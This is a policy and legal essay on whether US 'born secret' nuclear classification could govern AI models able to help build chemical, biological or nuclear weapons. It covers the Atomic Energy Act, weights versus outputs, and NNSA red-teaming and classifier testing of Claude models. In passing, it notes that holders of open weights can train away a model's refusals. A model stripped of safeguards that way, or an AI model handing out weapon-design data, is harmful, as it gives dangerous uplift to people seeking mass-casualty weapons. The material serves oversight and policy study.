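# Born-secret classification as a model for governing AI models with weapons capability

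## What does it mean for information to be born secret?

Information is born secret, or born classified, when the law makes it secret from the moment it comes into existence, whoever created it and whether or not any official has looked at it. United States law contains one such rule. Congress wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to protect knowledge of the atomic bomb, kept the rule when it rewrote the Act in 1954, and has left it in force since. The phrase does not appear in the statute. Richard Hewlett, then chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced the idea in an essay printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Hewlett wrote that officials considered certain information born classified even if it arose "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

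One proposal would extend this rule from nuclear physics to AI models. Congress would declare that the weights of any model that could seriously help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon are secret from the moment they are created, even if a private company trained the model with its own money on public text. The company could not publish the weights, and it would have to keep them in guarded facilities and let only people with security clearances handle them.

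The proposal relies on three terms. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to answer dangerous questions. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so the developer can't recall the copies. Weapons uplift is the added ability to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that a person, group or state gains from using a model. Uplift depends on the user as much as on the model, because it is measured against what the user could already do. An explanation that saves a student months of reading may contain nothing new for a state weapons laboratory.

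### Two systems of secrecy

Most American government secrets are national security information, and the President sets the rules for them by executive order. Presidents rewrite those rules fairly often. Nixon replaced Eisenhower's 1953 order in 1972, and Carter replaced Nixon's in 1978. The Energy Department's rules in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations still cited Executive Order 13526 in August 2026.

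Under this system nothing is secret until an official decides that it is. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the nuclear rules, describes the step as a positive determination by an "original classifier" that the information fits the order's definition. The government must also own, produce or control the information. Carter's order spelled out what this meant for outsiders: officials could not classify the product of private research that drew on no classified material unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it. (Patents are a partial exception. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 a defence agency can have the Patent Office freeze a private inventor's application, though here too an official has to issue an order.)

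Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's category for nuclear information, is established by statute, so a President cannot abolish it with a new order. Information that meets the statutory definition is Restricted Data without anyone deciding to classify it. On Quist's reading, officials have no power to add information to the category, only to remove it. The category also covers information that the government does not own or control. When the New York City Bar Association studied the rule in 1967, it called nuclear data "born secret" and every other kind of defence information "born free".

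Both systems use the levels Top Secret, Secret and Confidential, which grade the damage a disclosure could do. A Secret document can be either national security information or Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act governs it only if it is Restricted Data.

### From the Manhattan Project to the present Act

The rule grew out of wartime practice. The Army kept everything about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, secret by default, including its existence. The first bill for civilian control of atomic energy, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced on December 20, 1945, would instead have let "basic scientific" information circulate freely and allowed a new Atomic Energy Commission to restrict only "related technical" information. The technical category was roughly knowledge of how to do something, as opposed to knowledge that it can be done.

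Over almost four months of hearings, McMahon's committee gave up trying to separate science from technique, a distinction Hewlett calls unworkable. News of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada pushed the senators further toward control. They also had a legal worry, since Secretary of War Robert Patterson told them that the Espionage Act did not stop anyone from communicating "information of military value that is discovered or developed by private persons". The committee renamed the "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and created the category of Restricted Data. The Act became law on August 1, 1946. When the Commission took over from the Army in January 1947, it inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, and somebody had to review nearly every one before it could be released.

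By 1953 companies wanted to build power reactors but needed secret data to do so. Congress therefore replaced the Act on August 30, 1954, with a version that opened some Restricted Data to private industry, and it nearly dropped automatic secrecy as well. According to a 1980 article by law professor Mary Cheh, which the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, the congressional committee in charge of the bill first amended its draft to require the Commission to classify information by an affirmative decision. Assistant Attorney General J. Lee Rankin objected that prosecutors would then have to prove that an official had properly classified the leaked information, which might require putting classification guides into evidence, some of them secret themselves. The committee restored the old wording, so today's born-secret rule reflects the convenience of prosecutors as well as fear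 of the bomb.

### How the Act works

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects: the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry paraphrases "all data" as "all information", so the term covers more than measurements. The word "design" was new in 1954, and Congress defined it to include research and development data as well as drawings and blueprints. "Research and development" in turn includes "theoretical analysis", so a page of equations can qualify even if no device has been built.

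The definition contains no test of harm and does not mention who produced the data. Taken literally, it covers a good deal of ordinary reactor engineering. The Act is tolerable only because it exempts data that officials have declassified under section 142. (Sections 141 and 142 are codified at 42 U.S.C. 2161 and 2162.) Section 142 directs the Commission to determine "from time to time" which data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", to release them, and to review the rest continuously. The 1946 test was stricter, since it allowed release only if publication would not "adversely affect" defence and security. Quist reads the change to "undue risk" as a move toward weighing risks against benefits. Officials declassified much reactor technology under the new test.

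Congress abolished the Commission in the 1970s, and its classification powers now belong to the Department of Energy. Data that relate mainly to the military use of weapons can leave the category only if the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense both agree, and the President settles disagreements over their publication. The two departments may also move such data into an intermediate category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, these data are still secret, but the departments protect them much as they protect ordinary defence secrets.

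Under the Department of Energy's current rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, but officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible. People with access to classified information must not comment on the accuracy of anything already in print. Officials may also find that new information in a declassified field is Restricted Data, unless it has spread widely in open literature.

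Section 145, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires contractors and licensees to agree in writing to let nobody see Restricted Data until the government has investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and found that access "will not endanger the common defense and security". This finding is a security clearance, which the Energy Department labels Q for full access or L for limited access. Under section 146, the Commission has "no power to control or restrict the dissemination of information" except what the Act or another law grants, a limit that became important in later arguments.

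The criminal provisions depend heavily on who the defendant is and what that person intended or had reason to believe. The table is based on the current U.S. Code text for sections 224 through 227.

| Section | Conduct | Who can commit it | State of mind to be proved | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, $100,000 fine, or both where the prison term is short of life |
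| 224(b) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Anyone | Reason to believe the data will be used for either of those ends | Ten years, $50,000 fine, or both |
| 225 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent, as in 224(a) | As in 224(a) |
| 226 | Removing, altering or destroying documents used in certain nuclear work | Anyone | Intent, as in 224(a) | Life in prison, or a term of years with a $20,000 fine |
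| 227 | Communicating Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Present and former federal employees, soldiers, contractors, licensees and their staff | Knowing, or having reason to know, that the data are Restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

Until 1969 the gravest of these offences could carry the death penalty. Only section 227 requires no thought of harming the country, but it applies only to people with a tie to the government and carries no prison term. To convict anyone else, a prosecutor has to prove the defendant's state of mind about injury to the United States or advantage to a foreign state. Creating Restricted Data is not one of the offences, and Quist also notes that the Act forbids only passing it to people who are not authorised to have it.

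Prosecution comes after the secret is already out, but Section 232 of the Act lets the government act sooner. Under this section, titled *Injunction proceedings* in the U.S. Code, the Attorney General may ask a court to stop a person who "is about to engage" in a violation of the Act. A judge decides without a jury or proof beyond reasonable doubt, both of which a conviction would need. An injunction against a planned publication is a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it reaches the public.

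### Did Congress mean to cover private work?

The rules described so far clearly apply to government laboratories and their contractors. Officials have argued since 1947 over whether they also apply to people working without government money or access to secrets, and Congress has never explicitly answered the question. What such people would produce is called privately generated Restricted Data.

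The argument that the section covers private work begins with the words "all data", which set no limit on source. Attorney General Tom Clark took this view in a July 1947 letter to the Commission, finding "considerable indication" that Congress meant to reach all atomic development, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". But he conceded that applying the section to private activity was "not lacking in difficulties" and suggested that Congress remove the doubt, perhaps by adding the words "whatever the source of origin". The Commission passed the letter to its oversight committee in Congress, which did nothing with it. Patterson's testimony also supports this reading, since he had named private discoveries as a gap in the Espionage Act before the senators wrote the new category.

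For a decade the Commission avoided the issue by keeping nearly all sensitive work under contracts or access agreements. Private interest in uranium enrichment then forced the Commission to address it. In July 1964 the staff drafted a regulation, Part 26, which stated for the first time that the definition covered everyone's information, including that of people who had never taken part in the government's atomic work.

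In 1965 Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reviewed the Act provision by provision and was not convinced that it covered private data. Barrett read Section 141, on controlling the spread of Restricted Data, as a statement of policy and not a grant of power. Section 145 tied security investigations to contracts and licences, which implied that the Commission had no control without one. Section 161(i) allowed rules to protect data "received by any person in connection with any activity authorized" under the Act, but private inventors produce their data themselves and don't receive it from anyone. Barrett admitted that the definition of Restricted Data, read alone, could include private data, but expected some sign of so drastic a step in the sections where Congress explained its reasons for regulating, and found none.

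Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer on the subject, replied that in 1946 the public and Congress cared above all about keeping "the secret of the bomb", and that the information provisions had to be read together in that light. Hewlett concludes that Parks did not strictly refute Barrett but put the regulation in a context that made its authority look stronger. The Justice Department later accepted the draft on condition that the Commission delete its specific references to criminal penalties. The revised text referred to injunctions instead.

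The draft drew a second round of objections after its publication in 1967. The New York City Bar Association found that the statute did not address private data, and called the unqualified definition "fragile support" for so large a limit on private rights. Both it and the American Civil Liberties Union thought the rule unconstitutional. Harold Green, a former Commission lawyer, accepted that the statute authorized the rule but doubted that the rule was constitutional or practical. Sharper definitions would have answered the complaint of vagueness, but the staff feared they would leave loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced, sent the legal questions out for more study. Part 26 never took effect, and the Commission went back to signing contracts that paid companies nothing and gave it legal control over their results.

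Cheh's article separates two questions that the earlier debate had conflated: whether privately generated information can be Restricted Data at all, and what follows if it can. On the first, Cheh finds that if Congress meant to include such information, it did so in a "highly ambiguous, equivocal, and uncertain way". On the second, Cheh argues that only the espionage-type offences would apply, because nothing in the Act empowers officials to impose clearances, storage rules or access permits on people with no link to the government. Section 146, which bars powers not granted, supports this argument. Cheh's reading of the text seems the most careful one. The definition is broad enough to cover the private inventor, but the provisions on investigation and safekeeping are written as if the government had handed out the data. Information can therefore be secret without anyone having a duty to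 guard it, and any statute that borrowed only the definition would have the same gap.

The executive branch has never given up its claim that Restricted Data can originate privately. Quist treats the point as settled, and the current rules in the Code of Federal Regulations explicitly allow the Energy Department to classify information that the government does not own, produce or control. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may do so, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. The Secretary first used this power on June 26, 2001, to classify a private laser process for separating isotopes.

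That procedure fits badly with the theory behind it, because information that is secret from birth shouldn't need the Secretary's decision to make it secret. The Code of Federal Regulations partly resolves the conflict, since new information within the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the department's classification office makes an initial determination. Quist argues that officials in this position only recognise a status the statute has already conferred, and that the language of "classifying" Restricted Data is loose drafting. In practice, the need for a written decision limits the department, which can't let a junior official claim a citizen's ideas as Restricted Data. It protects the citizen much less, because the citizen has to act before any decision exists.

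### A physicist in a library

A physicist who has never held a clearance or worked for the government might derive, from published books in a public library, a principle on which a nuclear weapon depends. Almost exactly this case came up in Congress in 1954, when Representative Durham asked a witness about a physicist who had no contact with the Commission, had never seen a classified document, and wrote a newspaper article that officials might regard as classified. The witness, Oscar Ruebhausen of the New York City Bar Association, was "very troubled" by it too and pointed to the lack of any exception for "the wholly innocent communication". Congress passed the Act without resolving the point.

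On the government's reading, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them, even though every book she used was public. They contain theoretical analysis that bears on weapon design, which is all the definition requires. Donald Kerr, an Energy Department official, told the Senate in 1978 that the first nuclear weapons had come from unclassified physics, and that the department was concerned about the assembly of information into "a confirmed working design". He said an author who reached that point from public sources would have "no rights to publish". A single principle is well short of a working design, so she would have some room to argue. She could also argue that the government had already released the principle, in which case the exception for declassified data would apply. Representative Paul McCloskey, in views attached to the report of the House Committee on Government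 Operations, proposed writing a broader version of that defence into the statute, so that neither lawfully published data nor anything derived from them could be Restricted Data. His bill would have settled her case in her favour, but the definition today contains no such exclusion.

She has committed no crime by thinking or writing. Quist notes the strange possibility that a person could originate Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it because she lacks a clearance. But none of the offences in the table covers leaving the notes in a drawer. Burning them is not an offence either, because section 226 requires hostile intent and protects only documents used in certain nuclear work, such as federally funded research.

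Suppose she shows the notes to a colleague. Section 224 covers this, because it applies to communication to "any individual or person", with no exemption for fellow scientists or fellow citizens. But the prosecutor would also have to prove her state of mind. She wants a second opinion on her algebra, so she does not intend to injure the country, and a jury would need some particular reason to think she foresaw the notes reaching a hostile user. The colleague has no such intent either, so reading the notes does not violate section 225. Section 227 requires no harmful purpose, but it does not apply to her because she has never been an insider. However, the section covers more people than "insider" suggests, including past and present employees of a contractor of any federal agency and anyone who has served in the armed forces. Read literally, it could cover a physicist whose university once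 employed her while under contract to an agency with no connection to nuclear weapons, or one who did two years in the Army.

Publication would strengthen the case against her, because foreign governments can read a journal article and a prosecutor could argue that she had "reason to believe" the data would give one of them an advantage. She could answer that a foreign weapons programme could already derive anything that a lone reader can derive from library books. McCloskey, who had been both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, expected juries to side with people like her. At hearings in March 1980, the FBI and the Justice Department also said they had little hope of convicting private citizens under the Act. McCloskey suggested to Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, that the threat of the law was a better weapon than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very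 well be true", but denied that it was deliberate policy.

If officials learn of the article before it appears, they can ask a judge for an injunction under section 232 without waiting for a jury trial. They did this in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. If the writer first sends them the manuscript and asks whether she may publish it, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide personally and in writing whether it is Restricted Data. Until the department makes a determination, it presumes under its rules that information within the definition is secret.

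## Does existing secrecy law already cover an AI model with weapons knowledge?

Someone with a capable AI model can ask for a result that a physicist in a library would have to work out herself through reading and algebra. This raises the legal questions of whether anything secret has come into existence, where it is, and who disclosed it. The Atomic Energy Act resolves some of these questions for nuclear weapons. It very probably covers what a model writes and may cover the model's weights, but it gives officials little power to make a private developer guard either. Chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent law.

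### Outputs, open weights and filtered services

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act already applies to AI. In their view, a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb are data on weapon design even if every fact in them was public. They rely on the 1979 case against *The Progressive*. Howard Morland had put together the magazine's hydrogen bomb article from interviews and public material, and the government argued that the article was dangerous because it disclosed certain concepts together for the first time. The judge granted a preliminary injunction. A language model combines scattered public facts for anyone who asks, so Zhang and Henderson think liability for such an output is likely.

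They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. They say the government classified his work. They expected that models reaching the level of a physics undergraduate would approach the same legal line, and today's models are well past that level.

A court can punish only a person or a company, although Zhang and Henderson write as if the model itself would be liable. Section 224 applies to whoever has "possession of, access to, control over" material involving Restricted Data and communicates it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers fits that description, even if nobody at the company has read the answer. A user who receives the data without passing it on commits an offence under section 225 only if she meant to injure the United States or help a foreign state. If she forwards the answer to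 a friend, she is in the same position as the physicist who showed her notes to a colleague.

It is harder to say whether the law covers a model's weights. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an open-weight model might themselves be born secret if nuclear information is embedded in them and the public can retrieve it. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be. The distinction matters in practice because a company can tighten a filter overnight but can't do the same with weights it has published.

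As a reading of the statute, though, the distinction is doubtful. A bomb blueprint is Restricted Data whether it is in a safe or in a newspaper, because the definition depends on what the data concern, not on who can get them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two models have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards, while only vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser ones. If those weights contained weapon-design data, both models would contain it. The safeguards affect whether the developer communicates the data to anyone, and therefore whether it risks prosecution under section 224 or an injunction under section 232.

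### Licensing models through access permits

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical about using the Atomic Energy Act. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, they searched federal law for existing powers to track and license advanced models, and ranked the results by likely relevance. The Atomic Energy Act came seventh of eleven groups, well behind the Defense Production Act and export controls. They judged it "somewhat unlikely" that officials would use the Atomic Energy Act to license models without new legislation.

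Bullock and colleagues sketched a way to apply existing secrecy law to AI models. The Department of Energy would issue a regulation declaring that models that fail stated safety criteria are, in its judgement, likely to be capable of producing Restricted Data. Developers of those models would then need a permit under Part 725 of Title 10, the rules under which the department already grants access to such data. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who went ahead without one. Bullock and colleagues expected free-speech challenges to this scheme. They also thought it might be hard to show in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would be used against the United States.

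The permit rules are also hard to apply to AI developers. Part 725 sets the terms on which companies may see Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy, but an AI developer isn't asking to see any. It owns a program that might produce such data, and the Act requires a licence to own a reactor but not to own a computer program. Section 146 is therefore an obstacle to applying the permit rules to developers, as is Barrett's 1965 objection that rules for data people receive do not fit people who produce their own. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of how the government might restrict AI research, likewise argues that this kind of authority must come from Congress. It uses the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research.

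These legal objections all remain, but the evidence about models has changed since 2024. As evidence that a model might derive Restricted Data, Bullock and colleagues could cite only narrower systems, such as one that had generated new toxic molecules and another that had rederived laws of physics from video. By 2026 a leading developer was publicly saying that its general-purpose model could help make some weapons, and government specialists had been testing commercial models on classified systems for two years.

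This makes a single lawsuit more plausible than a licensing scheme. If Energy Department specialists found that a model readily gave out design data, and its developer announced that it would release the weights, the Attorney General could immediately go to court under section 232, without any new regulation. The government would still have to persuade a judge that the release would violate the Act, which would depend on whether weights count as data and what the developer had reason to believe.

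### Do weights contain what a model can derive?

Whatever an AI model has learned is spread across an enormous set of numbers, called weights. A file of weights contains no readable sentences about bombs, so someone has to run the model and ask it a question to get any information out.

If a secret design had slipped into the training text and the model could recite it, it would be natural to call the weights a copy, since an encrypted document is still a document even though nobody can read it without a machine. More probably, the training text held only public information, which the model puts together when someone asks. In that case the weights are closer to a trained physicist who could work out a design but hasn't, and the Act does not treat a physicist's competence as Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson also worry that autonomous research systems might reconstruct nuclear secrets with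 outside tools. Part of such a result would come from a simulation program or a database and would never have been in the weights.

The Act's wording helps prosecutors somewhat, because Section 224 covers more than documents that state a secret outright. It extends to any "plan, model, instrument, appliance, note, or information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". ("Model" meant a physical model in 1954.) A government lawyer could call the weights an instrument that incorporates the data. But the weights can only incorporate data that already exists, so the government would still have to show that it does.

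A sensible court would probably look at how much the user has to contribute. If a layman can reliably get a correct design by asking a short question, the weights contain that design for practical purposes. If the design appears only after a weapons expert has divided the problem into parts, discarded the wrong answers and filled the gaps, the expert has created the data during the session. Most real cases would fall somewhere between these, and only someone who already knows the correct design could judge where.

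Timing is also a problem, because nobody can tell by inspecting new weights what they will produce. Developers find out by testing, and a better prompt or further training can bring out an ability that the first tests missed. On a strict reading, an open-weight model might therefore have been Restricted Data for a year, on thousands of private computers, before anyone discovered it. The people with copies would not be criminals unless they had acquired them with hostile intent, but they would run some risk if they kept sharing the file after the discovery became public.

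Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights attributable to nuclear information would be secret. For decades, officials have blacked out the secret parts of nuclear documents and released the rest. Doing the same to a model would be much harder, because many of the weights that help it with bomb physics also help it with a student's homework on reactors.

### What a developer has reason to believe

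Zhang and Henderson think developers' own statements may prove the "reason to believe" that section 224(b) requires. In October 2024, Anthropic referred to its earlier warning that frontier models might pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years, and said it now thought those risks were substantially closer. Zhang and Henderson also note that Judge Robert Warren did not separately examine the publisher's state of mind in the *Progressive* case. He seems to have assumed reason to believe once the government had shown that the information could do harm.

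This argument is weaker in a criminal court than Zhang and Henderson suggest. Warren was ruling on a preliminary injunction, and they acknowledge that his ruling binds nobody. The statute also refers to data that "will be utilized" to do harm, and a general warning that models might one day help somebody is much weaker than a belief that particular data will be used that way. Much of what developers publish also concerns non-nuclear weapons. Anthropic's most definite statements in 2026 are about chemistry and biology, which the Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover.

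Publishing weights strengthens the case, because foreign weapons laboratories can download them. Notice from the government would strengthen it further. If the Energy Department told a company that its model gave out design data and the company released the weights anyway, it would have trouble persuading a jury that it saw no danger. An official finding about one model is much better evidence than an essay about the future of AI. Relying on the finding is also better policy, because companies will soon stop writing risk warnings if prosecutors cite them in indictments.

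Section 227 can apply even when the person disclosing the data neither intended nor expected harm. It covers the staff of any federal agency's contractors, so it may apply to more AI companies than one would expect. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each. On a literal reading, the section now covers the staff of all four companies. It is unlikely to apply to a chatbot answer that no employee had seen. A deliberate release of weights that officials had already identified as Restricted Data would fit the section better, although the only penalty is a fine.

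### Does the Act displace state AI laws?

Under the doctrine of field pre-emption, state law gives way when Congress has taken over a whole subject. Zhang and Henderson apply this doctrine to SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have made developers liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that the Atomic Energy Act already regulates the nuclear part of what the bill covered, and that the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state law. The federal government may therefore have exclusive authority over the risks of nuclear information.

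The Supreme Court's decisions on nuclear power suggest that the Act displaces less state law than this. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983) the Court held that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, but it let California keep a moratorium on new reactors because the state's reasons were economic. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) it allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination from a federally licensed plant. The Act also has a savings clause of a sort in Section 274, which preserves state regulation for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards but does not mention information.

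Those cases were about reactors and plutonium, and a state that tried to decide which weapon data may circulate would surely lose. A general duty on AI developers is different, because a developer can obey both it and the Atomic Energy Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, enacted in 2025 after SB 1047 failed, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but lets them redact what national security requires. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for that law and for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. A state law like California's would conflict with the Atomic Energy Act only if it demanded the details of a nuclear test. The Atomic Energy Act does not displace state rules on chemical and biological risk, because it does not cover those weapons.

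### How the government tests models for nuclear knowledge

A tester has to know what the Restricted Data are to find out whether a model produces them. OpenAI wrote in the system card for o1, a model from 2024, that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests, which limited how much of the weapons process it could assess, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy. An uncleared tester can check parts of an answer against textbooks but can't tell whether the decisive step is right. A cleared specialist can tell, but can't freely discuss the answer, because telling a company that its model got something right would confirm a secret. If the model does produce a working design, the transcript is itself Restricted Data, so the test has to run on a classified system.

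The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, leads the whole government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's *AI* page. The department itself coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or testing it by trying to break it, in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose the findings.

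After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. The NNSA provided a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to have it. Anthropic then turned the list into the classifier. Because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats, they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

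Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but conversations about nuclear weapons are rare among real users. With so few real cases, even a small rate of false alarms could produce more incorrect flags than correct ones. Some false alarms appeared soon after Anthropic began running the classifier on live traffic, when news from the Middle East prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

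The public learns very little from this. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it does not run nuclear or radiological evaluations itself. It relies on the NNSA, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance with it, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, examines four kinds of catastrophic risk, including two that concern chemical and biological weapons but none that concerns nuclear ones. The contents list of the September card has a long section on chemical and biological tests and no nuclear heading. These three documents do not show whether any Claude model has ever produced Restricted Data.

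The arrangement is also voluntary and depends on good relations. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson then told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Meanwhile, other developers were joining a separate programme. In May the Commerce Department announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026).

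Zhang and Henderson think the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer that refused to cooperate, if they suspected its model of disclosing nuclear secrets. But officials would first need a reason to suspect the model, and smaller developers have no established route to the NNSA. Zhang and Henderson therefore want published thresholds and a clear process for all developers, starting with open-weight models, where a mistake can't be undone.

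### No equivalent for chemistry and biology

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it said it was difficult to be fully confident of this. No American statute makes knowledge of how to make such weapons secret from the moment it is created.

The ordinary classification system doesn't cover a model that a company trains on public text with its own money. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information about the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, but only if the government owns, produces or controls that information. The government could meet that condition by paying for the training or buying an interest in the model. Officials can also classify their own tests of how dangerous the model is, even if its weights are on a public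 website.

Congress has passed strong laws against the weapons themselves, and Bullock and colleagues examined whether any of them could apply to an AI model. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 forbids making or possessing biological agents for use as weapons, or knowingly assisting a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention has similar terms. Both let the government sue to prevent a violation, so it could try to block the release of a dangerous model by arguing that the release amounts to knowing assistance. Bullock and colleagues found no precedent for such a suit, and they doubted that courts would treat creating a general tool as knowingly helping someone unknown to the developer.

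The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain pathogens and toxins, gives the Department of Health and Human Services power to set "safeguard and security measures" against terrorist access to them. One could stretch that phrase to cover software that helps people make the pathogens. Bullock and colleagues expected a court to rule that the department would exceed its powers if it based an AI licensing system on that reading.

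Section 842(p) of Title 18 makes it a crime to teach or distribute instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction, including chemical and biological weapons. The person sharing them must intend that someone use them for a violent federal crime, or know that the particular recipient intends to. A company that publishes a model's weights for everyone has no such intent and knows nothing about any particular recipient.

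Federal science policy is consistent with this. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, after several years of argument about Soviet access to American university research. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and where national security requires control of federally funded research, the means of control is classification. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified work unless a statute provides for it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters.

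The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. A model whose weights a company keeps private therefore falls outside the definition, while an openly published university model arguably falls within it. The directive matters more for its effect on training data. For four decades it has helped keep American biology research openly published, and any developer can train a model on that research. Congress could override the directive at any time, because its own terms make it subject to statute.

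### The bird flu papers

Officials found out in 2011 how little they could do without a statute. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier, who led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his to *Nature*.

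The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals print the general findings and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The editors were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them for public health. Officials could not find a workable way to do this. Export rules and the Freedom of Information Act both made it awkward to share unclassified information with some people and withhold it from others.

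Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause on such experiments in January 2012, and it lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised manuscripts in March and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

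On paper, the US government had the power to classify the work. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had held classification authority since 2001, and federal money had paid for the research. But Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta, reviewers had copies of the papers, and US classification has no legal force in Rotterdam. A born-secret rule would have had no force there either, though it would have applied to Kawaoka in Wisconsin from his first successful experiment. The Dutch government had more control over Fouchier. It required him to get an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad, and granted the licence in April 2012.

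Persuasion, funding and embarrassment led to a delay of about six months, which was long enough for a serious debate. Most of the people involved were publicly funded scientists who cared what their funders thought. A private AI company under commercial pressure, or an anonymous group that posts altered weights online, might care less.

### The trouble with secrets that are already in print

If Congress passed a born-secret law for biology, it would have far less to protect than the 1946 Act did. The first bomb designs came out of a closed wartime project, so the government started with nearly all of them in its own files and could decide what to release. Biologists routinely publish their work, and they put the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses in public databases so that others can make vaccines and tests. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook University built infectious poliovirus from its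 published sequence, using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. In 2005 American scientists published the full sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and described how they had reconstructed it.

A statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would have to specify how it treats published biology. If it covered that material, it would make ordinary textbooks secret and much of medicine illegal to teach. If it exempted published data and anything derived from them, as Representative McCloskey proposed for nuclear information in 1980, it would exempt most of what a model trained on public text could output. The remaining option is to exempt the published facts but treat certain combinations of them as secret. The government took that position against *The Progressive*, but it would be harder to defend in biology, where thousands of laboratories combine the same facts every week for good reasons.

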